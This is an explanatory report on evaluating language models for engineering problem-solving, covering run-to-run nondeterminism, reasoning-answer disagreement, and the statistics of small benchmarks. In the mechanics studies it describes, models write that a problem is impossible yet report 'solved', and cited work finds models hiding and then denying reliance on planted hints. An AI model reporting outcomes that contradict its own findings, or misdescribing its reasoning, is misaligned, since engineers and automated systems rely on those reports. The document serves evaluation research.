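*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* summarizes Yuan and colleagues as showing that reasoning models' replies diverged within about the first 100 tokens on essentially every problem. Accuracy changed far less than the text did, so most of the diverging replies must have reached the same answer. An evaluator who compares replies word for word will therefore find much more inconsistency than one who compares answers.

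### Provider changes, limits and failed calls

A commercial model can also change between trials. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers may replace a model with a new version under the same name without telling users. OpenAI has offered a "system fingerprint" with its replies, which helps users notice such changes. Some services also put the current date into the hidden instructions that precede a user's prompt, and *Dating the Model* (2026) found that this affects evaluation results. When the researchers held the date fixed, they got identical outputs over multiple runs. These outputs were more consistent than those in the other studies of temperature zero, but that may depend on the particular set-up. An evaluator who spreads trials over several days should record the date and model version for each one.

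When reply length is limited, a difference in style alone can change the score. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, the standard deviation of a reasoning model's reply length on AIME was about 9,000 tokens under BF16, and the maximum length was 32,768. A model could thus finish a problem in one run and reach the limit in the next. Time limits have the same effect when a server is slow. Replies in the wrong format are a related problem. Guo and colleagues report that some models did not always fill in EngDesign's fields as instructed.

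Calls to outside tools can fail too. Rabanser and colleagues introduced faults such as timeouts and error messages with a probability of 20%. Most agents coped well, and the models differed more in how they handled reworded instructions. Real failures may be harder to recover from, especially if the evaluator's own software gives up after one failed call. Logging these cases separately helps, since an engineer would deal with an interrupted calculation differently from a wrong one.

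### Are newer models more consistent?

The studies disagree, partly because they measure different things. EngDesign's reasoning models had much higher ratios than its older chat models. In *ReasonBENCH*, Gemini 3 Flash had both the highest average score and the least variation between runs. GPT-5.4 mini scored higher than GPT-5 mini and varied less. GPT-5.4 nano also varied less than GPT-5 nano, but its average score was lower (0.45 against 0.51). When Potamitis and colleagues raised the effort setting on three models to make them reason more, neither quality nor consistency reliably improved.

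Rabanser and colleagues are more pessimistic about progress over time, although they also find reasoning models generally more reliable than others. Yuan and colleagues, however, found that among small models at temperature zero, reasoning models varied more. Their reasoning models wrote much longer replies, which gave rounding errors more chances to change the text.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how hard the tasks are for each model. If a model solves a problem 98% of the time, its results can vary little, so newer models should be very consistent on the textbook problems they have mastered. On harder problems, a better model can look less consistent because it sometimes solves problems that a weaker model fails every time. Something similar happened on TransportBench, where accuracy rose from 49.8% with Llama 3 to 60.5% with Llama 3.1 and the share of questions with mixed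 answers tripled.

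## When the written reasoning and the reported answer disagree

A single reply can also contradict itself. A model may work out in writing that a problem is impossible and still report it as solved. An engineer who reads the whole reply will see the warning, but software that reads only the reported status will pass the numbers on.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair has a valid problem and a version made physically impossible by changing one value or assumption. The prompt did not warn that a problem might be flawed. Every reply had to end with a block of structured data containing the answers and a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". A reply counted as a rejection if its status was "cannot solve" or if it withheld a required answer.

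### A gauge reading that cannot be right

One pair describes a 7.8 m beam resting on a bed that can push it up but cannot pull it down. The beam carries loads of 130 kN at 3.7 m and 510 kN at 6.2 m from its left end. The two versions differ only in a gauge reading, which shows that the left end has risen by 3.49 mm in the valid version and sunk by 2.84 mm in the flawed one.

A rough hand calculation shows that the left end must rise. Treat the beam as rigid. The two loads then act like one load of 640 kN at a distance from the left end of

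$$\frac{130\times 3.7+510\times 6.2}{640} = 5.69\ \text{m}$$

which is 2.11 m from the right end. To balance this load, the bed's pressure has to form a triangle with a base of 3 × 2.11 = 6.33 m, so the remaining 1.47 m on the left is off the bed. With the bed stiffness in the problem, the left end rises by about 1.6 mm. The real beam also bends, which lifts it further. In the full solution, 2.15 m of the beam is off the bed and the end rises by 3.49 mm.

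Two separate solvers certify that solution. Both solve

$$EI\,w'''' + k\,w\,H(w) = \sum_i P_i\,\delta(x-x_i)$$

where $w$ is the downward deflection, $EI$ is the beam's bending stiffness, $k$ is the stiffness of the bed, and each load $P_i$ acts at a point $x_i$. $H(w)$ is 1 where the beam presses into the bed and 0 where it has lifted. The hard part is finding where contact ends. One solver uses exact formulas for the part in contact and narrows down its edges. The other calculates along the beam from one end and corrects its starting values until the conditions at the far end hold. The answers have to agree to one part in a million. OpenSees, an independent structural analysis program, also reproduces the lift-off. The equation has only one solution, so the left end cannot be down.

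The other flawed problems involve a load beyond a beam's collapse load, a curved strip too shallow to snap through, a disk spun past its burst speed, and a shrink-fitted disk described as tight after a spin test has loosened it. OpenSees checks three of the five types. These checks guard well against programming errors, but two solvers can still be built on the same wrong interpretation of the problem.

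Four models handled the false gauge reading differently. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra wrote that the reading contradicted the lift-off, since the beam should lift by about 3.49 mm, and reported "cannot solve". Anthropic's Fable 5.1 noted the same contradiction but set the reading aside, solved the beam without it and reported "solved". Sonnet 5 took the reading as proof that the end had stayed in contact. Haiku 4.5 used it as an input.

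### Stating the flaw and reporting "solved"

Three recent Anthropic models failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. Opus 5 missed seven, Fable 5.1 three and Sonnet 5.5 two. All 12 replies stated the flaw. In 11 of them, the model answered a corrected problem and still reported "solved". In eight of those it disregarded the gauge reading, in two it replaced an impossible load with the largest load the beam could carry, and in one it treated the shrink fit as loose. In the twelfth, Opus 5 put the impossible load into its calculation and got a bending moment of 126 kN·m, which does not correspond to any state of the beam.

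Five of the 11 corrections appeared only in the prose, so a program that read only the status and the reason field would have missed them.

Sonnet 5 rejected only three of the 30 impossible problems. In 14 cases it made the check that should have revealed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion. Opus 4.8 rejected seven. It stated the flaw in eight of the problems it failed to reject, and in five of those eight it gave numbers for the impossible state. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected ten impossible problems but also 14 valid ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand. Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems.

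Skill at mechanics does not fully explain these differences. GPT-5.5 solved fewer of the 25 separate valid problems than Opus 4.8 (16 versus 19), but it rejected more impossible problems (28 versus seven).

The finding about the 12 misses is narrow because eight of them come from the gauge problem, where ignoring one bad measurement is natural. Language models classified the replies and agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.89), but no engineer checked their labels.

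### Three runs, then a very different fourth

Yang and Wang had seven models attempt the 25 valid problems three times. GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 in every run. GPT-6-Sol solved 23 in its first run and 24 at least once, but only 16 in all three. The first-run scores alone therefore don't show how much less consistent GPT-6-Sol was.

The number of impossible problems each model rejected also varied between runs. Out of 30, Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 in its three runs, while Sonnet 5.5 rejected 28, 29 and 28. On the first nine pairs the researchers wrote, Opus 5 rejected three, six and nine, and Fable 5.1 rejected seven, nine and six.

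About a day later, the researchers ran Opus 5 again with the same prompts, and it rejected only 12 of the 30. It still solved 28 of the 30 valid versions, against 29 before. If every reply were an independent draw at the rates seen in the first three runs, a result as low as 12 would almost never occur. Either the service had changed, although it reported the same model name, or something affected many replies in a run at once. The data are not enough to tell which. Three runs close together may therefore badly understate how much a model's behavior varies.

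One of the study's comparisons also did not hold in the retest. Opus 5 had originally rejected 23 impossible problems and Opus 4.8 had rejected seven, but in the retest they rejected 12 and nine. Sonnet 5.5 kept its lead over Sonnet 5, though a usage quota cut the Sonnet 5 run short.

### A status that can say "flawed"

Alongside this retest, the same four models received a prompt that offered "flawed" as an answer instead of "cannot solve" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. The prompt did not tell them to check the problem. The table shows the change from the ordinary prompt to the new one. "Both right" means the model solved the valid version and rejected the impossible one.

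| Model | Pairs | Impossible, rejected | Valid, solved | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 30 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 30 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 16 | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

Rejection rose significantly for every model except Sonnet 5.5, which had little room to improve. But three models solved fewer valid problems, and Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 each rejected two valid problems, having rejected none before. Sonnet 5's starting figure of 0 is partly due to missing data, since six of its 16 calls returned no reply.

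In an earlier experiment with five Anthropic models and nine pairs, the models gave 18 rejections out of 45 under the ordinary prompt. They gave 43 with an added instruction to check the problem, 43 with the new status field, and 44 with both. These runs took place at different times, so they cannot show that the two changes are equally effective. A low rejection rate under the ordinary prompt is poor evidence that a model cannot find the flaw.

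### Loads at a known distance beyond collapse

A model might accept an impossible load simply because it cannot calculate the limit accurately. To test this, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, placed loads and speeds at known distances from collapse or burst. They made 4,860 calls to 12 models. If the limit is $c$ and the problem states a load or speed $d$, the margin is

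$$m = \frac{d}{c}-1$$

so a positive margin makes the problem impossible.

In one of their steel beams, a span of 4.5 m carries a load of 340 kN, placed 1.8 m from one end and 2.7 m from the other. The section can resist a bending moment of 213.4 kN·m. The span collapses when the steel yields fully at both ends and under the load, so that it turns at those points as if on hinges. This happens at a load of

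$$P_c = \frac{2M_pL}{ab} = \frac{2\times 213.4\times 4.5}{1.8\times 2.7} = 395\ \text{kN}$$

or 395/340 = 1.162 times the original load. The problem asks for the bending moment that remains after someone raises the load to 1.511 times its original value and removes it. That is 30% beyond the limit, so the beam would collapse first and the moment does not exist. The other three questions about the beam still have valid answers.

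Opus 5 calculated the limit as 1.1623 and wrote that the stated load could not be reached, but then gave a value for the moment and reported "solved". In a version that also asked for the collapse limit, Gemini 3.8 Flash entered 1.162 as one of its answers and still reported "solved", so the contradiction was in the structured data.

Two solvers again certify each limit. For the beams, one finds the collapse pattern that needs the least load, which gives a limit at or above the true one. The other finds the largest load the beam can carry without exceeding its strength anywhere, so its limit is never too high. The two results agree almost exactly.

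The main set had 20 impossible and 20 valid beams, and 18 impossible and 18 valid disks. In separate questions, each model calculated ten limits without having to judge any load or speed.

| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Impossible disks rejected (of 18) | Valid problems solved (of 38) | Valid problems rejected (of 38) | Limits accurate (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 20 | 18 | 38 | 0 | 10 |
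| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20 | 18 | 38 | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 20 | 18 | 37 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 19 | 17 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 18 | 17 | 33 | 0 | 10 |
| Fable 5.1 | 15 | 17 | 38 | 0 | 10 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 | 12 | 31 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 19 | 10 | 6 | 18 | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3 | 18 | 34 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 17 | 38 | 0 | 10 |
| Opus 5 | 1 | 9 | 38 | 0 | 10 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 36 | 0 | 9 |

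Opus 5 solved every valid problem and calculated every limit accurately, but it rejected only one in 20 impossible beams. The largest median error in the limit for any model was 0.014%, about 700 times smaller than a 10% overload. So poor calculation cannot explain why three models accepted beams loaded 10% to 30% beyond the collapse limit.

GPT-6-Luna rejected 19 impossible beams, but it also rejected 15 of the 20 valid ones, so its rejections are weak evidence that it can tell the two apart. Gemini 4 Argon missed 17 impossible beams, but it accepted only two of them and returned no answer for the other 15.

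Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash together answered 74 impossible problems as if they were solvable. In 27 of those replies, all from the two Opus models, the text either stated that the load or speed exceeded the limit or gave a limit lower than the load or speed. Another 29 used an altered version of the mechanics, which usually made the problem solvable. The remaining 18 showed no sign of a check.

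A second run of the main set produced similar totals but different verdicts on individual problems. Opus 5 gave the same verdict both times on only 11 of the 18 impossible disks. It had rejected half of them the first time, so unrelated verdicts the second time would have matched on about nine. Its overall rejection rate was fairly stable but nearly useless for predicting whether it would reject a particular disk again.

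### Asking only whether the design is possible

Yang and Wang then wrote 40 new beam problems and 40 new disk problems, half of them impossible. In one version, the model answered all the usual questions. In another, it only had to say whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed.

When asked only about feasibility, Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs and accepted all the valid ones. When it had to give full answers, it accepted 21 of the same 40 impossible designs, even though the prompt told it to report "cannot solve" if any quantity had no valid value. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was tested only on the beams, rejected all 20 impossible designs when asked about feasibility but accepted six in full answers. Both models can therefore judge feasibility very well when that is the whole task, but these results do not show that they made the same judgment while writing full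 answers.

A model may report "solved" to avoid throwing away its valid answers, but the evidence for this explanation is mixed. On the original beams, Opus 5 rejected three of 20 under the ordinary rule, ten when the rule said to decline if any quantity had no valid value, and 14 when each answer had its own status, which seems to support the explanation. But when the researchers tested it directly by asking for more valid answers alongside the impossible one, Opus 5's rejections rose from 14 of 20 to 18, whereas the explanation predicts a fall. Separate statuses also didn't reliably help on the new designs, where Opus 5 made four more rejections on the beams and three fewer on the disks.

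Giving Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 a Python tool made no detectable difference. For 22 of the 28 impossible problems that Opus 5 accepted when it had the tool, its own code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed.

### How much could be ambiguity?

The beam problems did not state which cross-section to use at the middle support, where two spans with different cross-sections meet. Both solvers use the weaker section there, which is the standard rule. Using the stronger section would make 14 of the 20 impossible beams solvable. Comparing the two solvers could not have revealed the omission because both made the same choice.

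Ambiguity does not explain most of the misses, however. On the six beams that are impossible either way, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rejected one and Opus 4.8 rejected none. When the researchers stated the rule and declared all the data exact, Opus 5 rejected five of the 20 original beams, up from none under the original wording. For 13 of the 15 beams it did not reject, it still wrote that the load was impossible.

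With data given to two or three significant figures, an engineer would reasonably treat a load 0.3% above the limit as being at the limit. All the impossible beams with margins up to 3%, and the disks with margins up to 1%, could be possible if the printed inputs were rounded from slightly different true values. The beams with margins of 10% and 30% stayed impossible in every combination of rounded inputs the researchers tested, so those results are more reliable.

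The counts of what the replies stated are less certain than the counts of rejections. A text-matching program labeled what each reply stated. GPT-6.1-Sol labeled a sample without seeing the program's labels and agreed with the program on 83 of 94 replies. For replies that the program labeled as stating the violation, the two agreed on 32 of 38 (84%), just short of the 85% that the researchers had required in advance. No person checked either set of labels.

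### Two scores for one reply

A grader who reads the text and a program that reads the status can score the same reply in opposite ways. Suppose a rubric for the flawed gauge problem gives 4 points for finding that the left end lifts, 4 for stating that the gauge contradicts this, and 2 for not presenting any results as valid for the problem as written. The four replies would score as follows:

| Reply | Text rubric (of 10) | Status check (of 1) | Numbers match the valid version (of 1) |
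|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Fable 5.1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows what would happen if a benchmark's authors had mistyped the gauge reading without noticing. Their answer key would contain the lift-off solution, so Fable 5.1 would get full marks and GPT-6-Astra would get none, even though it was correct to refuse.

The choice of score can also reverse a ranking. In the first study, GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30 impossible problems and Opus 5 rejected 23. But Opus 5 stated the flaw in all 30 of its replies, whether or not it rejected the problem, while GPT-5.5 stated it in 26.

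Neither score is wrong. An engineer who reads Fable 5.1's reply learns that the gauge is faulty and gets a usable solution, which may be more helpful than a refusal, but an automated design program that acts on the status would treat the faulty reading as sound. Benchmarks should therefore report the two scores separately, and a rubric could include a criterion such as "the reported status agrees with the reply's conclusion".

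Disagreement between reasoning and answer also occurs outside engineering. Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to scan for it in safety tests of three other models. The scanner distinguished six kinds of disagreement, including reasoning that points to one conclusion when the answer commits to another, and reasoning that raises a consideration the answer ignores. Rates ranged from 0% to 26%, depending on the model and the test, and were generally higher for multiple-choice questions than for open-ended ones. These rates are rough, because the scanner missed all five examples of self-contradictory reasoning in a trial on 60 labelled examples, and for one model it had only summaries of the reasoning.

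### Does the text reflect the computation?

A reply whose reasoning and answer agree may still give a false account of how the model reached the answer. The usual test is to plant a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, an accurate account of the reasoning should mention it. Santano summarizes two recent results. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned the hint in their written reasoning in fewer than 20% of the cases where they used it. Walden and Wanner (2026) found that models would deny relying on hints even when asked directly.

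Other evidence is more favorable. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A long engineering calculation is probably such a task, since few models could find the lift-off of a beam without writing out intermediate steps. But the paper also cites 2026 work in which models often kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. This is a particular concern when a model reasons at length in a separate text and then writes a tidy solution for the grader.

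*Position* (2026) describes another test, which changes the factors described as decisive in the written reasoning and checks whether the model's answer changes as that reasoning implies. The gauge problem provides a small test of this kind. Fable 5.1 wrote that it had set the gauge reading aside, and its numbers matched the correct solution whether the gauge showed a rise or a fall. This supports its account of what it ignored but does not show how it calculated those numbers.

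A model grader cannot close this gap by reading more carefully. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) points out that a grader can judge whether the visible reasoning plausibly supports the answer, but has no access to the internal computation. The paper proposes tracing signals inside the model as it writes and comparing them with examples of faithful and unfaithful reasoning, but customers of commercial models do not have the access this requires. Tool logs are easier to get and are better evidence than prose, because they record calculations that really ran. Even so, Opus 5's Python logs show that it had computed the limit but do not explain why it reported "solved".

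Graders can still use a step score to assess the written work, because an engineer can check a derivation without knowing what produced it. The score is unreliable as evidence of how the model thinks. For example, a model that wrote the right check on one beam may not apply it to the next. Rubric criteria should therefore describe what is on the page, such as "states that the load exceeds the collapse load", rather than "recognizes that the beam would collapse", which a grader cannot verify from the reply alone.

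## What a small test set with few repetitions can show

In Yang and Wang's study, GPT-6-Sol solved 23 of the 25 valid mechanics problems (92%) in its first run. Another 25 problems of the same kind could have produced a quite different score. Evaluators express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method that covers the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For 23 out of 25, the interval runs from 75% to 98%. The result is therefore consistent both with a model that fails on one such problem in four and with one that almost never fails.

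The interval comes from Wilson's formula of 1927. If $\hat p$ is the share of $n$ problems that the model solved, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two limits are

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Results on a single problem are even less certain. Suppose a model finds the correct reactor volume in all three of its trials. If its true success rate on that problem is $p$, three successes in a row have a probability of $p^3$. The lowest rate that would still produce them at least 5% of the time is

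$$p = 0.05^{1/3} \approx 0.37$$

At one-sided 95% confidence, three successes in three trials do not rule out a model that fails almost two times in three. Ruling out every success rate below 90% would take 29 successes in a row.

Labels such as "stable success" for single problems therefore need care. A model that has a 0.8 chance of solving each problem on any trial would pass all three trials on about half of the problems, but would be no more dependable on those than on the others.

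### Why 25 problems with three trials are not 75 problems

A second trial on the reactor problem helps to show whether the model was lucky the first time, but it says nothing about how the model would do on a heat exchanger. Splitting the score into two parts makes this precise. Let $p_i$ be the model's true success rate on problem $i$, and let $e_{it}$ be the luck of trial $t$, which averages zero. With $n$ problems and $k$ trials on each, the average score is

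$$\bar s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i+\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{k}e_{it}$$

The first part varies because another set of problems would have other success rates. If $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the success rates between problems, an average over $n$ independent problems has a variance of $\sigma_b^2/n$. The second part averages $nk$ separate pieces of luck. If $\sigma_w^2$ is the typical variance within a problem, this part has a variance of $\sigma_w^2/(nk)$. The two parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

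$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}$$

More trials shrink only the second term. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. Suppose both variances are 0.08, which is possible for a model that averages 80%.

| Problems | Trials on each | Calls to the model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
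| 25 | 1 | 25 | 0.080 |
| 25 | 3 | 75 | 0.065 |
| 25 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.057 |
| 75 | 1 | 75 | 0.046 |

Running 75 problems once each reduces the error much more than running 25 problems three times each, though both take 75 calls. Even unlimited repetitions of the 25 problems would leave a larger error than running 75 problems once.

An evaluator who treats the 75 trials on 25 problems as independent would report a standard error of 0.046 instead of 0.065. The resulting "95%" interval would cover the true value only about 83% of the time. In general, this mistake makes the interval too narrow by a factor of

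$$\sqrt{1+(k-1)\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

where $\rho$, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance that lies between problems.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured these quantities for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems with five runs each. The median $\rho$ was 0.74, and intervals that treated all the runs as independent were about half as wide as they should have been. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems, so repetition has little variation to average out. Unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. The runs used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, so repetition may help more at higher temperatures.

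If the evaluator only wants to know how the model does on these 25 problems, the choice of problems adds no uncertainty, and the standard error with three trials per problem is $\sqrt{0.08/75}=0.033$. Treating the trials as independent gives 0.046, which is too small for new problems and too large for the existing ones. Most readers of an engineering benchmark care about new problems. But the problems in the set are not a random sample from all of engineering, so even a correctly calculated interval covers only problems similar to them.

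The formula also assumes that trials on a problem are independent. If an error affects a whole session, as may have happened in Opus 5's retest, running more trials in that session would not reduce it.

### Versions of one template

Generated benchmarks have a similar weakness, because versions of one template are not independent problems. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this with a small mathematics model and school mathematics templates. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each of 100 problems came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten versions each.

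About three-quarters of the variance lay between templates. With a correlation of 0.74, ten versions of each of ten templates are worth about

$$\frac{100}{1+(10-1)\times 0.74}\approx 13$$

independent problems. EngTrace's 2,250 problems come from 150 templates, and at the same correlation they would be worth about 200. The true figure could be quite different, since the correlation depends on both the model and the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, where the tasks come from 12 software projects, only about 3% of the variance lay between projects for the typical system. Qiu suggests estimating the correlation from earlier systems' results before choosing the problems for a new evaluation.

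### Problems, trials or gradings

Grading adds a third term. If $\sigma_g^2$ is the variance between repeated gradings of one reply, and the grader scores each reply $g$ times, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}+\frac{\sigma_g^2}{nkg}$$

Suppose $\sigma_g^2$ is 0.02, and the evaluator has 25 problems with three trials each and one grading per trial. The standard error is 0.067. Grading all 75 replies a second time lowers it only to 0.066, whereas adding five problems lowers it to 0.061. Second gradings are worthwhile when the grader is noisier than the model, or when each trial takes hours of simulation and grading takes almost no time or money.

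This formula leaves out a grader's consistent leniency, which affects every reply. Stanford AIMS Lab includes separate variance terms for graders' overall leniency and for their leniency toward particular models. If overall leniency varies between graders with a standard deviation of 0.05, using a single grader adds 0.0025 to the variance of a score. The choice of 25 problems adds another 0.0032. Adding problems shrinks the 0.0032, but the 0.0025 would remain even with 1,000 problems. Only more graders, or expert labels that allow a correction for grader error, can reduce the grader's contribution.

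Gerek and colleagues found about four times as much variation between rubrics as between repeated gradings with the same rubric. An evaluator who can grade twice should therefore probably use a different grader or an independently written rubric the second time.

The choice between problems and trials depends on their cost. If preparing one more problem costs $c_p$ and running one trial costs $c_t$, the best number of trials per problem, as Zhou and colleagues calculate, is

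$$k^*=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_t}}$$

If scores vary as much between trials of the same problem as between problems, and a problem costs as much as nine trials, the best number of trials per problem is three. An expert-written problem might cost as much as 1,000 trials, which raises the best number to about 32. But the exact number matters little. With the same budget, the standard error would be only 12% larger with three trials per problem than with 32, although it would be 37% larger with one. If the problem set can't be extended, the only ways to reduce the error are to run more trials and to improve the grading.

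Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the variation within problems. In one example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its success rates on them are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance is 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them, for a total of 1/4. At zero temperature, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every success rate becomes 0 or 1 and the variance between questions alone rises to 1/4. A single trial is therefore no more precise than before, and repeating it no longer helps.

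Measuring consistency requires repeated trials, even when they are a poor way to improve the estimate of the average score, because one trial per problem cannot separate the variance between problems from the variance between trials of the same problem. Zhou and colleagues conclude that two or three runs are enough for a rough estimate of both variances. In their data, going from two runs to three narrowed the interval around the variance ratio by about 28%, and going from three to five narrowed it by another 15%.

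Consistency scores also need many problems. GPT-6-Sol solved 16 of the 25 mechanics problems in all three runs, so its pass^3 was 64%, with a Wilson interval from 45% to 80%.

### Comparing two models on the same problems

Suppose model A solves 23 of 25 problems and model B solves 20. To judge how strong the evidence is that A is better, the evaluator needs to know both these totals and how many problems only one of the models solved.

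| | Model B solved it | Model B failed |
|---|---|---|
| Model A solved it | 19 | 4 |
| Model A failed | 1 | 1 |

The 20 problems with the same result for both models are no evidence about which is better. Of the other five, four favor model A and one favors model B. If the models were equally good, each of the five would be like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as four to one, in either direction:

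$$p = 2\times\frac{\binom{5}{0}+\binom{5}{1}}{2^5}=\frac{12}{32}=0.375$$

Equally good models would therefore produce a split at least this uneven more than a third of the time. Even a split of five to none would give a p-value of 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so this test cannproduce a significant result with five disagreements. The smallest number of disagreements that could is six, and all six would have to favor the same model.

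The exact test is rather cautious on small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives a p-value of 0.22 here. For the size of the difference, it recommends an interval by Bonett and Price, which in this example runs from about −8 to 30 percentage points. The data therefore show neither that model A is better nor that the models are equal.

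Using the same problems for both models usually makes a comparison more precise because the same problems tend to be hard for both. In this example, the standard error of the difference is 0.088, compared with 0.099 if the evaluator ignores the pairing. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that the gain can be much larger, with paired comparisons revealing differences several times smaller than unpaired ones can.

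With several trials, the evaluator should average each model's results on each problem and compare the averages. Kassis (2026) did this in *Scientific Agents* to test whether a long professional profile in the prompt helps an agent solve bioinformatics problems. The agent attempted 60 problems three times with the profile and three times without it. The profile changed the solve rate by −11.7 points in the first trial, −18.3 in the second and 0.0 in the third. The average change was −10.0 points, with a 95% interval from −16.7 to −3.3. An evaluator who ran only one trial could therefore have found either no effect or a very large one.

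Evaluators can calculate in advance how small a difference they are likely to detect. Miller gives a formula for the number of problems:

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\big(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/k+\sigma_B^2/k\big)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the true difference, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the two models' variances within problems, and $\omega^2$ measures how much the difference in their success rates varies between problems. For a significance level of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the factor in front is 7.85. Miller's example gives 969 as the number of problems needed to detect a 3-point difference, but it uses 1/9 for $\omega^2$ where its assumptions give 1/12. With 1/12, the number is about 727.

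Most expert-written engineering sets are far smaller than either number. Suppose both variances are again 0.08 for each model, and the models' success rates have a correlation of 0.5, which makes $\omega^2$ 0.08. With 25 problems, the evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 27 points with one trial per problem, 20 with three, and 16 with unlimited trials. Detecting a 5-point difference with three trials per problem would take about 420 problems. Repetition helps more here than it does for a single model's score, because pairing has already removed part of the variation between problems.

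### Many models and small subfields

Benchmarks rarely compare just two models. Eleven models form 55 pairs, and if all were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce almost three false differences on average. Kassis uses Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value is too large. With 55 pairs, the smallest p-value must be below about 0.0009 for any difference to count as significant. On the exact McNemar test, two models must differ on at least 12 problems to reach that level, even if every difference favors the same model. That is nearly half of a 25-problem set.

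Holm's method is stricter than necessary when many comparisons share the same problems. For 30 or more problems, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf method, which estimates how strongly the tests depend on each other. But this method cannot make results from a small test set precise. Even with 99 problems and five runs, and without correcting for the number of comparisons, Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs in their ranking of 16 models.

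Picking out the top scorer creates a further bias. If eleven models each had an independent 80% chance of solving each of 25 problems, the top scorer would solve about 23 on average. A top score of 92% could therefore come from a model that is no better than the other ten, and its score would probably fall in a new test.

Subfield scores are often too uncertain to interpret. Suppose the 25 problems cover five branches of engineering with five problems each, and a model solves all five in thermodynamics but only three in structures. The Wilson intervals are 57% to 100% and 23% to 88%, so the model may well be equally good at both. Reporting "three of five" instead of "60%" at least shows readers how few problems are behind the score. If the purpose of a benchmark is to find weak subfields, each subfield needs about as many problems as a separate benchmark would.

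### Which method suits a small set?

Researchers agree that benchmark scores need error bars but disagree about how to compute them. Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends the normal approximation, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve. Miller also gives versions for related groups of questions and for paired comparisons, and considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or statistic is complicated. The bootstrap draws many new samples, with replacement, from the observed results and measures how much their averages vary.

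In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that expert-made benchmarks often have too few questions for the normal approximation. In their main test, they simulated models with known success rates on 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and checked how often each type of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the normal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely on small sets, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals did well.

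A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a statement of how plausible each success rate was before the test. Bowyer and colleagues treat all rates as equally plausible at first. After $s$ successes in $n$ trials, the plausibility of each rate follows a $\text{Beta}(1+s,\,1+n-s)$ distribution, and the interval covers its middle 95%. The differences between methods are easy to see with 25 problems:

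| Method | 23 of 25 solved | 25 of 25 solved |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 81% to 103% | 100% to 100% |
| Bootstrap | 80% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
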